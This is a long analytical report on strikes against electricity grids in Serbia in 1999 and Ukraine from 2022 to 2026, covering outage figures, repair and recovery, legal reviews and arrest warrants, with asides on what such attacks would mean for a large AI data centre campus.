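NATO's figure for the blackout of 2 May was 70 percent. Some reporters applied it to Serbia and others to the whole of Yugoslavia, but the difference is small because Montenegro had well under a tenth of the Yugoslav population. NATO seems to have meant the share of the country that was without power at one moment. OHR's *BiH TV News Summary, 3 May 1999* (1999), a digest of Bosnian television news by the international body overseeing the peace in Bosnia, described the Serbian system as having suffered "complete failure". Both descriptions can be true if the national grid stopped working as a whole while some areas kept local or imported power.

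The same figure of 70 percent was reported again three weeks later. Bosnian Serb television said that 70 percent of Serbia's territory had no electricity, according to OHR's *SRT News Summary, 24 May 1999* (1999), and the Yugoslav army claimed that the attacks of 22 May had taken down 70 percent of Serbia's power. The early May outage lasted hours and the late May one lasted days, so the matching figures alone would wrongly suggest that the two attacks had the same effect.

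Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force* reported that NATO turned off power in as much as 80 percent of Serbia "at a time". That was the peak, during the heavy raids of late May.

The 35 percent figure comes from a table in the same article and is the share of electric power capacity that NATO had destroyed. The table's estimates of damage to army bases match those the Pentagon gave on 10 June, the day the bombing ended. The 35 percent figure therefore probably comes from the same early assessment, made before analysts could inspect the damage on the ground. The table does not separate damage to power plants from damage to transformers and lines.

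The percentages are compatible because some measure how much of the country lost power and others measure how much of the power system was destroyed. On 2 May NATO cut power to 70 percent of the country while destroying almost nothing. In late May it cut power to up to 80 percent while destroying perhaps a third of the power system. Even if all of that third had been generating plant, about two-thirds of Serbia's generating capacity would have survived. Most of the blackout must therefore have come from problems in the transmission network that left stations unable to run safely or deliver power to users.

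### The following winter

Repairs had little outside help at first. On 26 April the European Union had banned companies from supplying services or technology to rebuild what NATO had destroyed, and the government was so short of money that it could not pay its army reservists on time. As the bombing ended, some prominent Belgraders were installing private generators and digging wells rather than waiting for the utility.

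On 20 September the UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, forecast significant electricity shortages for the winter and urged foreign help to reduce the risk of "random massive stoppages". At the end of October, OCHA's *An Update on the Energy Situation in the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia* (1999) reported important improvements, thanks in part to improvised repairs and better supplies of oil and natural gas. Neither assessment covered Kosovo, which was by then under UN administration. Five months after most of Serbia lost power in May, the grid was working well enough that the main worry was whether it could meet the winter peak.

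Full repair took far longer. Eight years after the war, *The Power Brokers* (August 2007), by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, reported that Serbia had still not fully restored the electricity infrastructure damaged in the wars of the 1990s. The country expected to import 494 million kilowatt-hours that winter, which a one-gigawatt data centre running at full power would use in about three weeks. The report also blamed slow reform of the energy sector, so the bombing can't account for the whole shortfall. A grid can evidently serve its existing users for years with repairs unfinished, but it has less power to spare for a large new user such as a data centre.

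### Whether the blackouts moved Milosevic

One reason to think the blackouts pushed Milosevic to settle is that he held out for two months, then accepted terms within two weeks of the first heavy raids on the grid. People close to his government told reporters that his associates, some of whom owned factories, were pressing him to settle before the bombing ruined the economy and perhaps the regime. The blackouts also stopped the water pumps, so even wealthy families in Belgrade could not entirely escape the effects. NATO's air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Short, said afterwards that he would have "turned the lights out" in Belgrade on the first night, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

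Other evidence points to a weaker role for the grid attacks. Serbs were tired of the war before the destructive raids on the grid began. Daily rock concerts in central Belgrade had drawn as many as 100,000 people early in the war, but by the third week of May only a few dozen came. That same week, families in south-central Serbia, angry about soldiers' deaths, were demonstrating to bring reservists home from Kosovo. Cole thought the graphite attacks had not been very successful at stirring up discontent. Power facilities made up only 19 of the roughly 420 fixed targets that NATO attacked. NATO was also destroying factories, bridges and oil refineries, and hundreds of thousands of people had lost their jobs.

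In the same weeks, Milosevic also lost any expectation of Russian support when Russia's envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, joined President Martti Ahtisaari of Finland in presenting the terms in Belgrade on 2 June. NATO governments had also begun to talk more openly about a ground invasion. RAND's *Operation Allied Force*, a summary of Benjamin Lambeth's study of the war, calls the air offensive as a whole crucial to Milosevic's decision but faults NATO for prolonging it through poor strategy and execution. Nobody has found a way to separate the effect of the blackouts from that of the rest of the bombing.

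Short's argument assumes that a blackout in March would have had the same effect as one in late May, which is doubtful. In the first weeks the bombing rallied even Milosevic's opponents behind him. By late May a concession that would earlier have looked like treason would be a relief, and Serbs celebrated in the streets when the raids ended. If the blackouts helped, they probably did so mainly by convincing the government that worse would follow.

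The leadership seems to have kept its power supply. In May, the opposition politician Dragan Veselinov urged the government to "come out of its bunker, where they have both electricity and water". Blackouts may have put pressure on Milosevic through the public and his associates, but there is little sign that they stopped the state from functioning. A rival trying to halt an AI project this way would be relying on public hardship to change a government's mind, which is much less direct than stopping the computers.

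### The review for the tribunal

International humanitarian law forbids deliberate attacks on civilian infrastructure, but it may permit attacks on "dual-use" infrastructure, which serves both soldiers and civilians, if the attacks are necessary and proportionate. *Air Power, Coercion, and Dual-Use Infrastructure* (2008), a legal and ethical analysis of the 1999 campaign, calls this a grey area.

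After complaints that NATO had committed war crimes, the prosecutor of the UN's International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) had a committee review the bombing. ICTY's *Final Report to the Prosecutor* covers environmental damage, depleted uranium, cluster bombs, target selection and five incidents in which civilians died: the attacks on a passenger train, a refugee convoy, Serbia's state television, the Chinese embassy and a village in Kosovo. The blackouts were not among them, so the committee never ruled on whether NATO could lawfully turn off most of a country's electricity.

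The committee's general reasoning still bears on the question. It started from the most widely accepted definition of a military objective, in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Under that definition, the target must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage. The committee added that civilian morale is not in itself a legitimate objective. By that standard, Shea's reason for the blackouts, cutting power to headquarters and communications, could justify an attack if the advantage was real, but the hope of turning a tired public against its government could not. Attacking an AI campus with its own power supply would raise less concern about harm to bystanders, but the attacker would still have to show what the campus contributed to military action.

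Proportionality is harder to assess for electricity than for most targets, because much of the harm can come later, as it did in Iraq. Human Rights Watch counted between 489 and 528 civilians killed directly by the bombing, in 90 incidents during the campaign. The count excludes anyone who died for lack of power or clean water, though that toll was probably far smaller than Iraq's.

The committee recommended that the prosecutor open no investigation into the campaign as a whole or into particular incidents. It wrote that in every case either "the law is not sufficiently clear" or investigators were unlikely to obtain enough evidence, according to the passage quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2000), a left-wing outlet opposed to the war. The prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, told the Security Council on 2 June 2000 that she accepted the recommendation (Amnesty International, 2000). Amnesty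 objected that the committee had not explained why evidence against NATO would be so hard to gather.

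## Ukraine, 2022 to 2023: attacks on substations

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, but for the first seven months it did not attack the power system systematically. On 10 October it began a campaign of missile and drone strikes on the grid that lasted five months, until the following March, compared with six weeks for NATO's raids on Serbia's grid. Ukraine's engineers worked under attack during the campaign and had to repair some substations several times.

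### The system on the eve of the attacks

Ukraine inherited a power system that Soviet planners had built for heavy industry, and by 2022 it was much larger than the country needed. *Towards a Green Transition of the Energy Sector in Ukraine* (2023), a United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) assessment based mostly on Ukrainian government data, gives an available capacity of 37.6 gigawatts at the start of 2022. *Attacks on Ukraine's Energy Infrastructure* (2024), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, gives a capacity of 44.1 gigawatts and winter demand of about 26 gigawatts. Wind and solar power seem to account for most of the difference between the two capacity figures. UNDP's figures for nuclear, thermal and hydroelectric plants add up to 37.6 gigawatts, which leaves out another 8.1 gigawatts of renewables.

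Not all of this surplus was reliable, because all the coal-fired units had outlived their design life and many were already out of service or in poor condition. Nuclear power was the most dependable part of the system and produced about half of Ukraine's electricity before the invasion. The largest of the country's four nuclear stations, at Zaporizhzhia, had 6 gigawatts of capacity. Russian troops seized it in March 2022, and it stopped generating in September.

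Until 24 February 2022, Ukraine's grid ran in sync with those of Russia and Belarus. The state-owned transmission operator, Ukrenergo, disconnected it that day for a planned test, hours before the invasion, and never reconnected it. Ukraine balanced its grid alone for three weeks, until European operators joined it to the continental system on 16 March, well ahead of schedule. The connection let Ukraine trade power and helped steady its frequency, because far more generators were now turning in step with its own. European operators capped how much power could cross the border, and by the winter of 2023–24 the limit on imports was 1.7 gigawatts.

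Ukraine had no general shortage of electricity before October, despite losing the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Factories had cut production and millions of people had left, so the remaining power stations could meet demand.

### Five months of strikes on the network

The first strikes, on 10 October, caused outages in eastern regions such as Kharkiv and western ones such as Lviv, according to the Warsaw research institute OSW (2022). Ukrenergo imposed emergency cuts, the government asked people to use less power between 5 and 10 pm, and the energy minister suspended electricity exports from the next day.

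The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine counts at least 13 waves of attacks from October 2022 to February 2023, in 19 of the country's 24 regions and in Kyiv. The attacks of 10 October, 15 and 23 November and 16 December were among the heaviest, and another large one followed on 9 March 2023. Totals depend on the definition of a wave; the think tank DiXi Group, for instance, includes only attacks that the energy ministry or Ukrenergo described as "massive".

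Russia aimed mainly at the transmission network but also hit some power stations. It did not strike the reactors of the three nuclear stations still under Ukrainian control. Much of the country's steadiest supply therefore survived, but it became harder to deliver. UNDP found that damage to substations, lines and control rooms was the main reason customers went without power, and that sending electricity from west to east was especially hard.

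By April 2023, strikes had damaged 42 of Ukraine's 94 major high-voltage substations, or 45 percent. UNDP sometimes describes the 42 as transformers, and the UN mission gives 45 percent as the share of autotransformers damaged, which are large transformers connecting parts of the grid that run at different high voltages. All three figures seem to come from the same count, but the difference between them matters because a substation can hold several transformers and lose only one. Ukrainian officials also said that practically every key substation had been hit at least once. Both claims can be true if "key" meant a smaller group of substations, or if some hits did no serious damage.

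Ukraine's available generating capacity also fell, reaching a low of 13.9 gigawatts at the end of 2022. By 30 April 2023 it had recovered to about 18 gigawatts.

| Gigawatts available | Start of 2022 | 30 April 2023 | Main reason for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 13.8 | 7.7 | Russian occupation of Zaporizhzhia |
| Large thermal stations | 14.3 | 4.6 | 6.6 damaged, 3.1 under occupation |
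| Combined heat and power | 2.9 | 1.4 | Damage |
| Hydroelectric | 6.6 | 4.7 | Damage |
| Total without wind and solar | 37.6 | 18.4 | |

Russia's occupation accounts for a little over 9 of the 19 gigawatts of capacity lost, nearly as much as its missiles and drones. An attacker using only air power would have removed far less. The UN mission attributes about 18 gigawatts to occupation, but that looks more like the loss from all causes.

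Early claims about the power stations were also too pessimistic. On 18 October President Zelensky said that strikes had destroyed 30 percent of them, and the Centre for Information Resilience's *Weaponising Winter in Ukraine* repeats the figure. Ukrenergo's data showed 6 of 75 thermal units destroyed and 16 damaged at the end of December, after ten more weeks of attacks. That is 29 percent in total, so Zelensky's figure probably included damaged stations. Another 22 units were undamaged but idle because coal or gas could not reach them.

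UNDP estimates that the average household spent a total of five weeks without electricity between 10 October and the end of December, or about ten hours a day. The outages also stopped water and heating in freezing weather. According to the UN mission, the strikes killed at least 116 civilians and injured at least 379.

### 23 November 2022

By late November the grid had almost no margin left. Ukrenergo's head, Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, said no thermal or hydroelectric station was fully intact, as UBN's *The Russians have damaged almost all large thermal and hydroelectric power plants* (2022) reported on 23 November. Scheduled power cuts were keeping supply and demand in balance when Russia attacked again that afternoon.

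The damage to the grid lowered its frequency, and automatic protection disconnected every unit at the three working nuclear stations. Almost all the thermal and hydroelectric stations also stopped, according to the energy ministry in Interfax-Ukraine's *DTEK announces resumption of operation of its power plants, power grids*. Much of the country lost power at once. Zaporizhzhia, which no longer generated electricity but still needed it to cool its reactors, switched to diesel generators. The nuclear operator Energoatom said in Rubryka's *Power restored at Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2022) that this was the first time in the industry's 40-year history that no nuclear unit in Ukraine was running.

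The automatic shutdown deepened the blackout but protected the generators. Oleksandr Kharchenko, a Ukrainian energy analyst, said in Media Center Ukraine's *Oleksandr Kharchenko, Director at the Energy Industry Research Center* that engineers could restart the stations quickly because the protection had worked. He said the grid was running as a single system again within 10 to 11 hours. The energy minister also said the grid was reunified on the night of 23–24 November, according to Ukrinform's *Energy Ministry*.

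| Time | What came back, or what officials expected |
|---|---|
| Night of 23–24 November | The grid runs as one system again, 10 to 11 hours after the collapse |
| Morning of 24 November | Grid power returns to Zaporizhzhia for its own needs |
| During 24 November | Hydroelectric and thermal stations raise output, and operators reconnect customers in steps |
| Evening of 24 November | The minister expects nuclear stations to start supplying the grid |
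| One to two days after the nuclear restart | Ukrenergo expects normal nuclear output, and scheduled cuts in place of emergency ones |

Hydroelectric stations restart before nuclear ones because their turbines need little power to start and can change output within minutes. A nuclear unit needs outside power for its pumps and a grid steady enough to absorb hundreds of megawatts, so it has to wait until other stations have restored a stable grid. Interfax's *Ukrainian power system gradually recovering after 'emergency shutdowns'* quotes Ukrenergo as saying that the nuclear shutdowns made this recovery slower than after earlier attacks.

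Ukraine reunited its grid in ten or eleven hours, close to the 12 hours Portugal took to restore power to customers after the Iberian blackout of 2025, when its grid had not been bombed. But many Ukrainian users waited longer for power, because the reunited grid still had too little supply. According to Babel, Kudrytskyi later announced that every region had supply, that the three nuclear stations were running and that the link to the European grid was working again. That link had not been strong enough to prevent the collapse.

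Priority status helped little in those first hours, because the authorities had almost no electricity to allocate. On-site generation protected the most sensitive sites. Ukraine told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, that the three nuclear stations had also been relying on diesel generators for back-up.

### How crews restored supply

After each attack, operators first rerouted power around the damage. The old Soviet network was extensive and had lines at several voltages, so it often offered a second path to the same city. *The Staying Power of Ukrainian Lights* (Jermalavičius, Rõigas and colleagues, 2025), a study for an Estonian think tank that Estonia's grid operator funded, lists this spare capacity first among the reasons the system survived.

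Ukrenergo attributed the speed of repairs to having thousands of engineers and technicians on its payroll, so that it did not depend on contractors. The law allowed energy companies to protect some of these staff from conscription, and regional distribution companies lent one another crews and equipment. Kudrytskyi said that "this war is also a competition of engineers" and claimed that his side had won the first winter.

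The kind of damage mattered at least as much. In several cases crews got a substation working by replacing smaller equipment next to the transformers. UNDP distinguishes damage to this equipment from more serious damage that would require new transformers. By the end of March 2023 crews had fully restored 29 of the 42 damaged substations, and the other 13 were operating with restrictions.

Replacing a large transformer was much harder. Ukraine's main lines run at 750 and 330 kilovolts, while most of the European network uses 400 and 220, so few foreign utilities had suitable transformers to donate. Lithuania, whose grid also dates from Soviet times, shipped a used autotransformer in early 2023. Ukrainian engineers adapted other donated equipment to fit. The Energy Community, an international body that links the EU's energy market with those of its neighbours, set up a fund for donors to pay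 for repairs. From January 2023, Ukraine also dropped value added tax on imported repair goods.

Ukraine could not get many new transformers quickly. Delivery took around six months according to UNDP, and energy executives told the UN mission in 2024 that some equipment took a year or more to make and install. Anything ordered after the first strikes would therefore have arrived after the winter. Early repairs must have relied heavily on spares that energy companies had stockpiled before the invasion. A year later, the IEA still described large autotransformers as difficult to obtain.

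Operators also learned to stop some generating units shortly before an expected attack, so that a hit on the grid would not set off a wider failure. Some Iraqi station managers had individually shut down their plants before the bombers arrived in 1991, but in Ukraine the practice was a national routine. UNDP credits it with keeping the system intact and speeding up its recovery.

Operators rationed power because repairs could not restore enough supply. Households knew in advance when scheduled cuts would happen, so they could charge phones and cook beforehand. Emergency cuts, which operators imposed without notice when the grid's frequency was in danger, were far more disruptive. This is why Kudrytskyi treated the return to schedules after 23 November as a milestone, although millions of people would still spend hours a day without power.

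Ukraine imported little electricity that winter, despite its link to the European grid. UNDP calls the volumes insignificant, though useful in January and February 2023, and they fell back to a minimum after mid-February. Imports mattered more the following winter, when Ukraine could generate about 17.8 gigawatts against peak demand of 18.5 gigawatts and imported the difference.

### Walls around the equipment

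At the end of December 2022 the government launched a programme of protective structures at energy sites. It had three tiers:

- **Sandbags and gabions**, which are wire cages filled with stones, to stop flying debris.
- **Stronger structures** to withstand a drone, or a missile that lands nearby.
- **Underground placement or heavy shelters** against a direct hit by a missile.

The main high-voltage substations had the first two tiers of protection by the end of 2023. Ukrenergo's management said in April 2024 that this protection had at least halved the effects of attacks on its substations. The figure comes from the company that relied on the structures, and air defences were improving over the same period, so it's hard to tell how much of the reduction came from the concrete and sandbags. Jermalavičius and colleagues report that the first two tiers did not hold against direct missile hits.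 The third tier was so expensive and slow to build that a country at war might not be able to afford it.

The walls cannot have contributed much to the recovery of early 2023, because builders had barely begun them when the shortage ended.

### How the shortage ended

The power shortage that began in October 2022 had mostly ended by mid-February 2023. Local cuts still followed some strikes, but Ukrenergo imposed no scheduled cuts in March or April. In April the government allowed electricity exports to resume, six months after suspending them.

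Russian strikes continued in the first three months of 2023, damaging 21 of the large substations, all but one of which had been damaged before. Supply recovered anyway, which is good evidence that crews were repairing the network faster than Russia could damage it.

UNDP gives the repair of substations as the main reason for lifting restrictions on the grid, but other conditions helped. The attacks were much less intense than in the autumn, and air defences were stopping most of the missiles and drones. The winter was mild, and electricity consumption from January to April was a third lower than in the same months of 2021. Early river floods raised hydroelectric output in those four months to 4.5 terawatt-hours, from 3.3 two years before, although many turbines were damaged. If demand had stayed at its pre-war level, Ukraine would have been well short of power even with the same repairs.

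The grid recovered but had little in reserve. Russia struck it only occasionally over the next year, and Ukraine got through the winter of 2023–24, which was also mild, with the help of imports, although repairs were still unfinished.

A one-gigawatt campus would have needed about a fourteenth of what Ukraine could generate at the end of 2022, compared with more than a quarter of Iraq's supply in September 1991. The government could probably have supplied that much by cutting off households for longer. Delivery would have depended on which substations were working, and a site in the west, nearer to the surviving nuclear stations, would have had a better chance of receiving power than one near the front.

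### The arrest warrants

Unlike the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Serbia, the International Criminal Court (ICC) considered the attacks on the grid. On 5 March 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Sergei Kobylash, who had commanded Russia's long-range bombers, and Admiral Viktor Sokolov, who had commanded its Black Sea Fleet. On 24 June they issued warrants for Sergei Shoigu, who was defence minister during the campaign, and Valery Gerasimov, chief of the general staff. The first two warrants cover strikes from at least 10 October 2022 until at least 9 March 2023, according to the court's statement in Interfax-Ukraine (2024).

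The judges did not need to decide whether each power station or substation was a civilian object or a military objective. If it was a civilian object, attacking it was a war crime. If it was a military objective, the attack was still a war crime, because the expected harm to civilians would have been clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage (Rappler, 2024). The warrants also allege the crime against humanity of "other inhumane acts", which concerns the campaign as a whole and requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. FIDH's *The International Criminal Court issues arrest warrants for two Russian military leaders* (2024), a statement by a federation of human rights groups, notes that the court had not previously alleged crimes against humanity in its Ukraine cases. A UN commission of inquiry had reached similar conclusions in March 2023.

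Russia's best legal defence would be the Pentagon's argument about Iraq, that soldiers and civilians share one grid. But the UN mission, writing about the strikes of 2024, argued that the military gain from weakening a whole national grid is too remote and hypothetical to count as the "definite military advantage" the law requires. A state that blacked out a region to stop one AI campus could name a more specific gain, but it would still have to justify the harm to everyone else on the network.

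A warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime, a much lower standard than the proof needed for a conviction. Russia does not recognise the court, and the court does not hold trials in the absence of the accused. In June 2024 the judges said that similar conduct appeared to be continuing. By then Russia had shifted its attacks mainly to power stations, and had put about 9 gigawatts of Ukraine's capacity out of action since March.

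## Ukraine, 2024 to 2026: attacks on power stations

In March 2024 Russia shifted the focus of its attacks from Ukraine's substations to its thermal and hydroelectric power stations. It kept hitting substations too, and by late 2025 it was also attacking gas production, the plants that heat cities and the smaller substations of local networks, according to *Electricity and gas supply in Ukraine* (Carr, Kalynych and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by a research project in Berlin.

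The Ukrainian economist Dmytro Boyarchuk suggests in *Ukraine’s Energy System Survived Winter, but the Political Risks Are Still Ahead* (2026) that Moscow spared the power stations at first because it expected a quick surrender and did not want to pay for rebuilding them. This is a guess about motives. A simpler explanation for the shift to attacking power stations is that, in the first winter, crews repaired the network faster than Russia could damage it.

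### Why a station takes longer to restore

Carr and colleagues note that generating capacity takes longer and costs more to restore than transmission. Operators can often route power around a wrecked transformer, but a thermal unit produces nothing if any one of its stages fails. Fuel heats a boiler, steam from the boiler turns a turbine, the turbine turns a generator, and cooling water condenses the steam for reuse.

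These components are also large and specific to their design. A boiler is a building-sized mass of welded tubes that crews have to repair in place. A large turbine rotor weighs tens of tonnes and fits only its own type of machine. Ukraine's coal units date from Soviet times, so crews often depend on parts from units of the same type that no longer run, as Iraqi engineers did in 1991.

Russia destroyed the Trypilska station south of Kyiv in spring 2024. The IEA reports that crews had only recently rebuilt it when drones severely damaged it again on 7–8 September 2025.

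Losing these stations also made it harder for Ukraine to match supply to demand. Demand climbs in the late afternoon, and coal and hydroelectric units can raise their output to follow it, whereas reactors run best at a steady level. Ukraine still had three working nuclear stations, which made up about half of its remaining capacity, but it was short of power for the evening peak and of generators that could respond quickly when something else failed.

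### What remained

Most accounts describe the damage by the generating capacity that remained. The IEA's figures cover dispatchable stations, which can run on demand, so they include nuclear power but not wind or solar. The lowest figure comes from the energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, quoted in Ukrinform's *Ukraine plans to restore 4 GW of power generation*.

| When | Gigawatts | What the figure counts | Source |
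|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | About 38 | All dispatchable stations | IEA |
| After the first year of war | About 19 | The same, without stations that Russia had occupied, damaged or destroyed | IEA |
| Mid-2024 | About 12 | The same, after the spring strikes | IEA |
| Autumn 2024 | About 15 | The same, after a summer of repairs | IEA |
| Autumn 2025 | 17.6 | What the energy ministry expected to have for the winter | IEA |
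| November 2025 | Under 13 | Analysts' estimate of working stations, without wind and solar | Carr and colleagues |
| After the winter's strikes | Under 10 | What the minister called operational | Ukrinform |

The ministry forecast 17.6 gigawatts before the heavy attacks of October 2025, although Boyarchuk later described that figure as capacity already back in service. From October to early March, strikes damaged more than 9 gigawatts at thermal, hydroelectric and combined heat and power plants (Ministry of Energy of Ukraine, 2026). Subtracting 9 from 17.6 leaves 8.6, which fits the minister's "less than 10". Nuclear stations accounted for 7.7 of the 17.6, so Russia had damaged nearly everything else, unless the ministry counted some units twice because Russia hit them again after repairs.

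By 5 March crews had partly restored 3.5 of the 9 gigawatts, so a count that day should be higher than the minister's. In August he put the figure after the winter at about 12 gigawatts, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia has destroyed 80% of Ukraine’s power capacity*. The difference may reflect those repairs. It may also reflect imports, because almost 2 of the 12.3 gigawatts Ukraine could supply on 12 February came from abroad, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Electricity deficit in Ukraine decreases from 5-6 GW to 4.3-4.5 GW* (2026).

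Percentages vary more than the gigawatt figures because people divide by different totals. *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity* (Aris, 2026) puts pre-war capacity at just under 60 gigawatts. Twelve gigawatts is about a fifth of that, but nearly a third of the IEA's total of 38. The larger total probably includes wind, solar and old units that had already stopped working. The minister said Russia had destroyed or damaged more than 80 percent of capacity, which the Euromaidan Press headline shortens to "destroyed". His figure includes stations that crews have since repaired.

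### One mild winter and one hard one

Ukraine came through the winter of 2024–25 better than feared. The IEA had warned of peak demand of 18.5 gigawatts and a shortfall of up to 6 gigawatts, but the weather was mild and demand peaked at 16.5 gigawatts. DiXi Group (2025) estimates that more than 15 gigawatts of available capacity allowed the country to avoid widespread scheduled cuts. Russia paused its strikes on energy sites in spring 2025. From June to September, Ukraine exported more electricity than it imported.

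Russia resumed large attacks in the autumn. On 10 October, strikes on thermal plants in Kyiv left 800,000 residents without power. The raids of 7–8 November hit coal stations especially hard.

Later that month, the Berlin researchers modelled the grid to the end of March, assuming Russia would not attack again. They expected the operator to have to cut off some users in 35 percent of hours, with cuts of up to 5.5 gigawatts, or about a third of peak demand. They expected users to go without six times as much energy as they had calculated from the state of the grid in October. The actual shortfall on frosty days that winter reached 5 to 6 gigawatts. Russia did keep attacking, but the forecast was close partly because crews restored about 1.4 gigawatts more between December and January than new strikes removed.

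On 24 December the energy company DTEK reported that some Ukrainians were without power for up to 20 hours a day, according to OSW's *A devastating blow to Kyiv’s energy infrastructure. Day 1406 of the war*. Carr and colleagues found that on 13 January, when cuts covered the whole country, operators had planned about ten hours of cuts.

Kyiv suffered one of its heaviest raids on 27 December. Within 24 hours crews had reconnected most customers, 748,000 in the city and 347,000 in the surrounding region. But three days later the energy ministry decided that the damage was too great for the eastern half of the city to return to scheduled power cuts. Reconnected customers were still not guaranteed electricity at any particular hour.

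### Kyiv in January 2026

Russia struck again on 6–7 January and a few days later, during the coldest winter for years. The Star's *Ukraine able to meet only 60% of electricity need after Russian attacks* (2026) reports that Kyiv's heat and power had still not fully recovered after a week on 16 January, when the morning temperature was minus 16 degrees. Shmyhal, two days into his job, told parliament that Russia had attacked every power station in the country.

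The government eased the curfew so that people could reach heated public shelters at night, and gave hospitals, schools and other critical services priority for electricity and heat. Shmyhal asked businesses to switch off illuminated signs and told even the large state railway, gas and arms companies to import at least half of the electricity they used, according to The Independent's *Ukraine’s battered power grid faces unprecedented challenge, energy minister says* (2026).

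Two more large attacks followed on 20 and 24 January. Air defences destroyed 93 percent of the incoming missiles and drones, but the rest still significantly damaged stations and networks, according to DiXi Group's *Russian War Against Ukraine* (2026). Between the attacks, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine, Shmyhal announced that Kyiv would gradually return from emergency power cuts to hourly schedules.

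By 12 February Ukraine could meet 75 percent of its forecast peak demand. Nuclear stations supplied 7.5 gigawatts and imports almost 2, so all other domestic sources together provided less than 3. A one-gigawatt data centre campus would have used about a twelfth of this supply when the grid was already about 4 gigawatts short.

Accounts of that winter disagree on whether the system collapsed. Boyarchuk writes that it did in several large cities, including Kyiv and Kharkiv, and that Russia had effectively cut the nuclear stations off from the national grid. *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Ukraine avoided a system collapse. Both can be right about collapse, since a city can lose power while the national grid keeps running. Boyarchuk's claim about the nuclear stations is too strong, at least for February, when they supplied three-fifths of the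 country's power.

### Imports and their limit

Imports were the quickest substitute for lost power stations, because the lines already existed. European operators raised their cap on the flow to Ukraine and Moldova from 1.7 gigawatts to 2.1 in December 2024, 2.3 in December 2025 and 2.45 in January 2026. Ukraine gets 85 percent of this, or about 2.1 gigawatts. Carr and colleagues found that imports rose each time the cap did. Ukraine's government hopes to bring cross-border capacity to 3.5 gigawatts within two years.

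Yet Ukraine often imported less than its limit. In the week of 19–25 January it imported 229 gigawatt-hours, an average of just under 1.4 gigawatts, or two-thirds of the limit. On 13 January, with ten-hour power cuts planned across the country, imports were at the limit for only four hours. During eight other hours, more than a gigawatt of import capacity went unused, enough to supply a one-gigawatt data centre campus.

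Carr and colleagues list several possible causes without settling on one. The data may be wrong, or planned cuts may have differed from the real ones. Caps on Ukrainian electricity prices may have discouraged traders from selling there. Damage to the network may have limited how much power could travel from the western border to Kyiv or the east. Some stations inside Ukraine also have to keep running to hold voltage and frequency steady, which leaves less room for imports.

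### Small generators and batteries

Ukraine has also tried to replace some of its large stations with many small ones. Most are gas engines or turbines, including some cogeneration units, which also heat nearby buildings. The IEA argues that small plants are more complicated and costlier to attack than large central ones. By July 2026 Ukraine had commissioned 1.8 gigawatts of small gas-fired units and planned a tender for another 1.5 gigawatts, according to Delo.ua's *1,8 ГВт уже працює* (2026). If the average unit produces 3 megawatts, the 1.8 gigawatts come from 600 machines, and losing one would reduce the country's generating capacity very little.

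A small generator's location matters as much as its size, because a generator close to its users can feed a hospital, a pumping station or a district without the high-voltage lines that an attacker is likely to have damaged. It is still vulnerable to fuel shortages. In early October 2025 strikes stopped almost 60 percent of Ukraine's gas production, according to government sources cited by the IEA, although unconfirmed reports in mid-November put 95 percent of it back in operation. Ukraine started the winter of 2026–27 with almost 16 billion cubic metres of gas in storage, and Interfax-Ukraine reports that DiXi's analysts expected no gas shortage if Russia did little damage to production.

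Building the units has been slow. In February 2026 Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, the former head of Ukrenergo, said there was no longer time to add a significant amount before the next heating season, because buying and connecting the equipment takes too long (razomua.media, *Next winter at risk*). He was largely right. The regions added 338.7 megawatts in three and a half months (UNN, *За последние 3,5 месяца регионы ввели в эксплуатацию 338,7 МВт децентрализованной генерации*, 2026). At that rate they would add less than 0.9 gigawatts in the nine months he was referring to, which is about a tenth of the capacity that strikes had damaged the previous winter.

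Some generators also stood idle after contractors had installed them. On 17 November 2026 the prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, was still urging officials to start them up, according to UNN's *Koretskyi called for accelerating the launch of distributed generation facilities* (2026). Kyiv, which needed generators most, had not built enough new capacity to replace the heat and power plants it lost the previous winter, according to the news digest h.ua's *Російські атаки спричинили знеструмлення в 12 областях України* (2026).

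Batteries store electricity but don't generate it. In September 2025 DTEK opened six battery sites across the country with a combined output of 200 megawatts, enough to supply 600,000 homes for two hours. They can respond almost instantly when a power station goes offline, which helps keep the grid's frequency stable. They can also store some power at night for the evening peak. But when full they hold 400 megawatt-hours, which a one-gigawatt data centre campus would use in 24 minutes.

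### Repair under repeated attack

Most of the recovery came from repairing the large stations. In June 2026 the government aimed to restore 6.2 of the 9 gigawatts before the heating season (Delo.ua, *Україна має відновити 6,2 ГВт пошкодженої генерації до початку опалювального сезону*). By late August crews had repaired 4.8 gigawatts and builders had finished about 200 concrete shelters around equipment, the minister told parliament (Ekonomichna Pravda, *Шмигаль звітував у Раді про підготовку України до зими*, 2026). President Zelensky had warned in February that some stations would be out of service throughout the next winter (RBC-Ukraine, *Massive scale*, 2026).

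Spare parts now move through a network of depots. In the period covered by its March report, the energy ministry received 1,713 tonnes of equipment from foreign partners and sent 3,336 tonnes to energy companies, so it was drawing on existing stocks as well as new donations.

Repairs do not last long. DTEK's crews have had to fix some sites dozens of times, according to UA.News' *DTEK Set a Record* (2026). DTEK reported reconnecting nearly 4 million households in the Odesa region in November 2026. About 2.4 million people lived there before the invasion, so the company must be counting the same homes several times.

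Repair has also become more dangerous. Shmyhal accuses Russia of deliberately striking repair crews (Vivdych 2026, *Fix it, get hit again*). According to h.ua, an attack on 2 December killed three energy workers in Kyiv, and ten more were injured there and in the Poltava and Chernihiv regions. Russia's intent is hard to establish from outside, because a second strike on a damaged site endangers repair crews whether or not they are the target.

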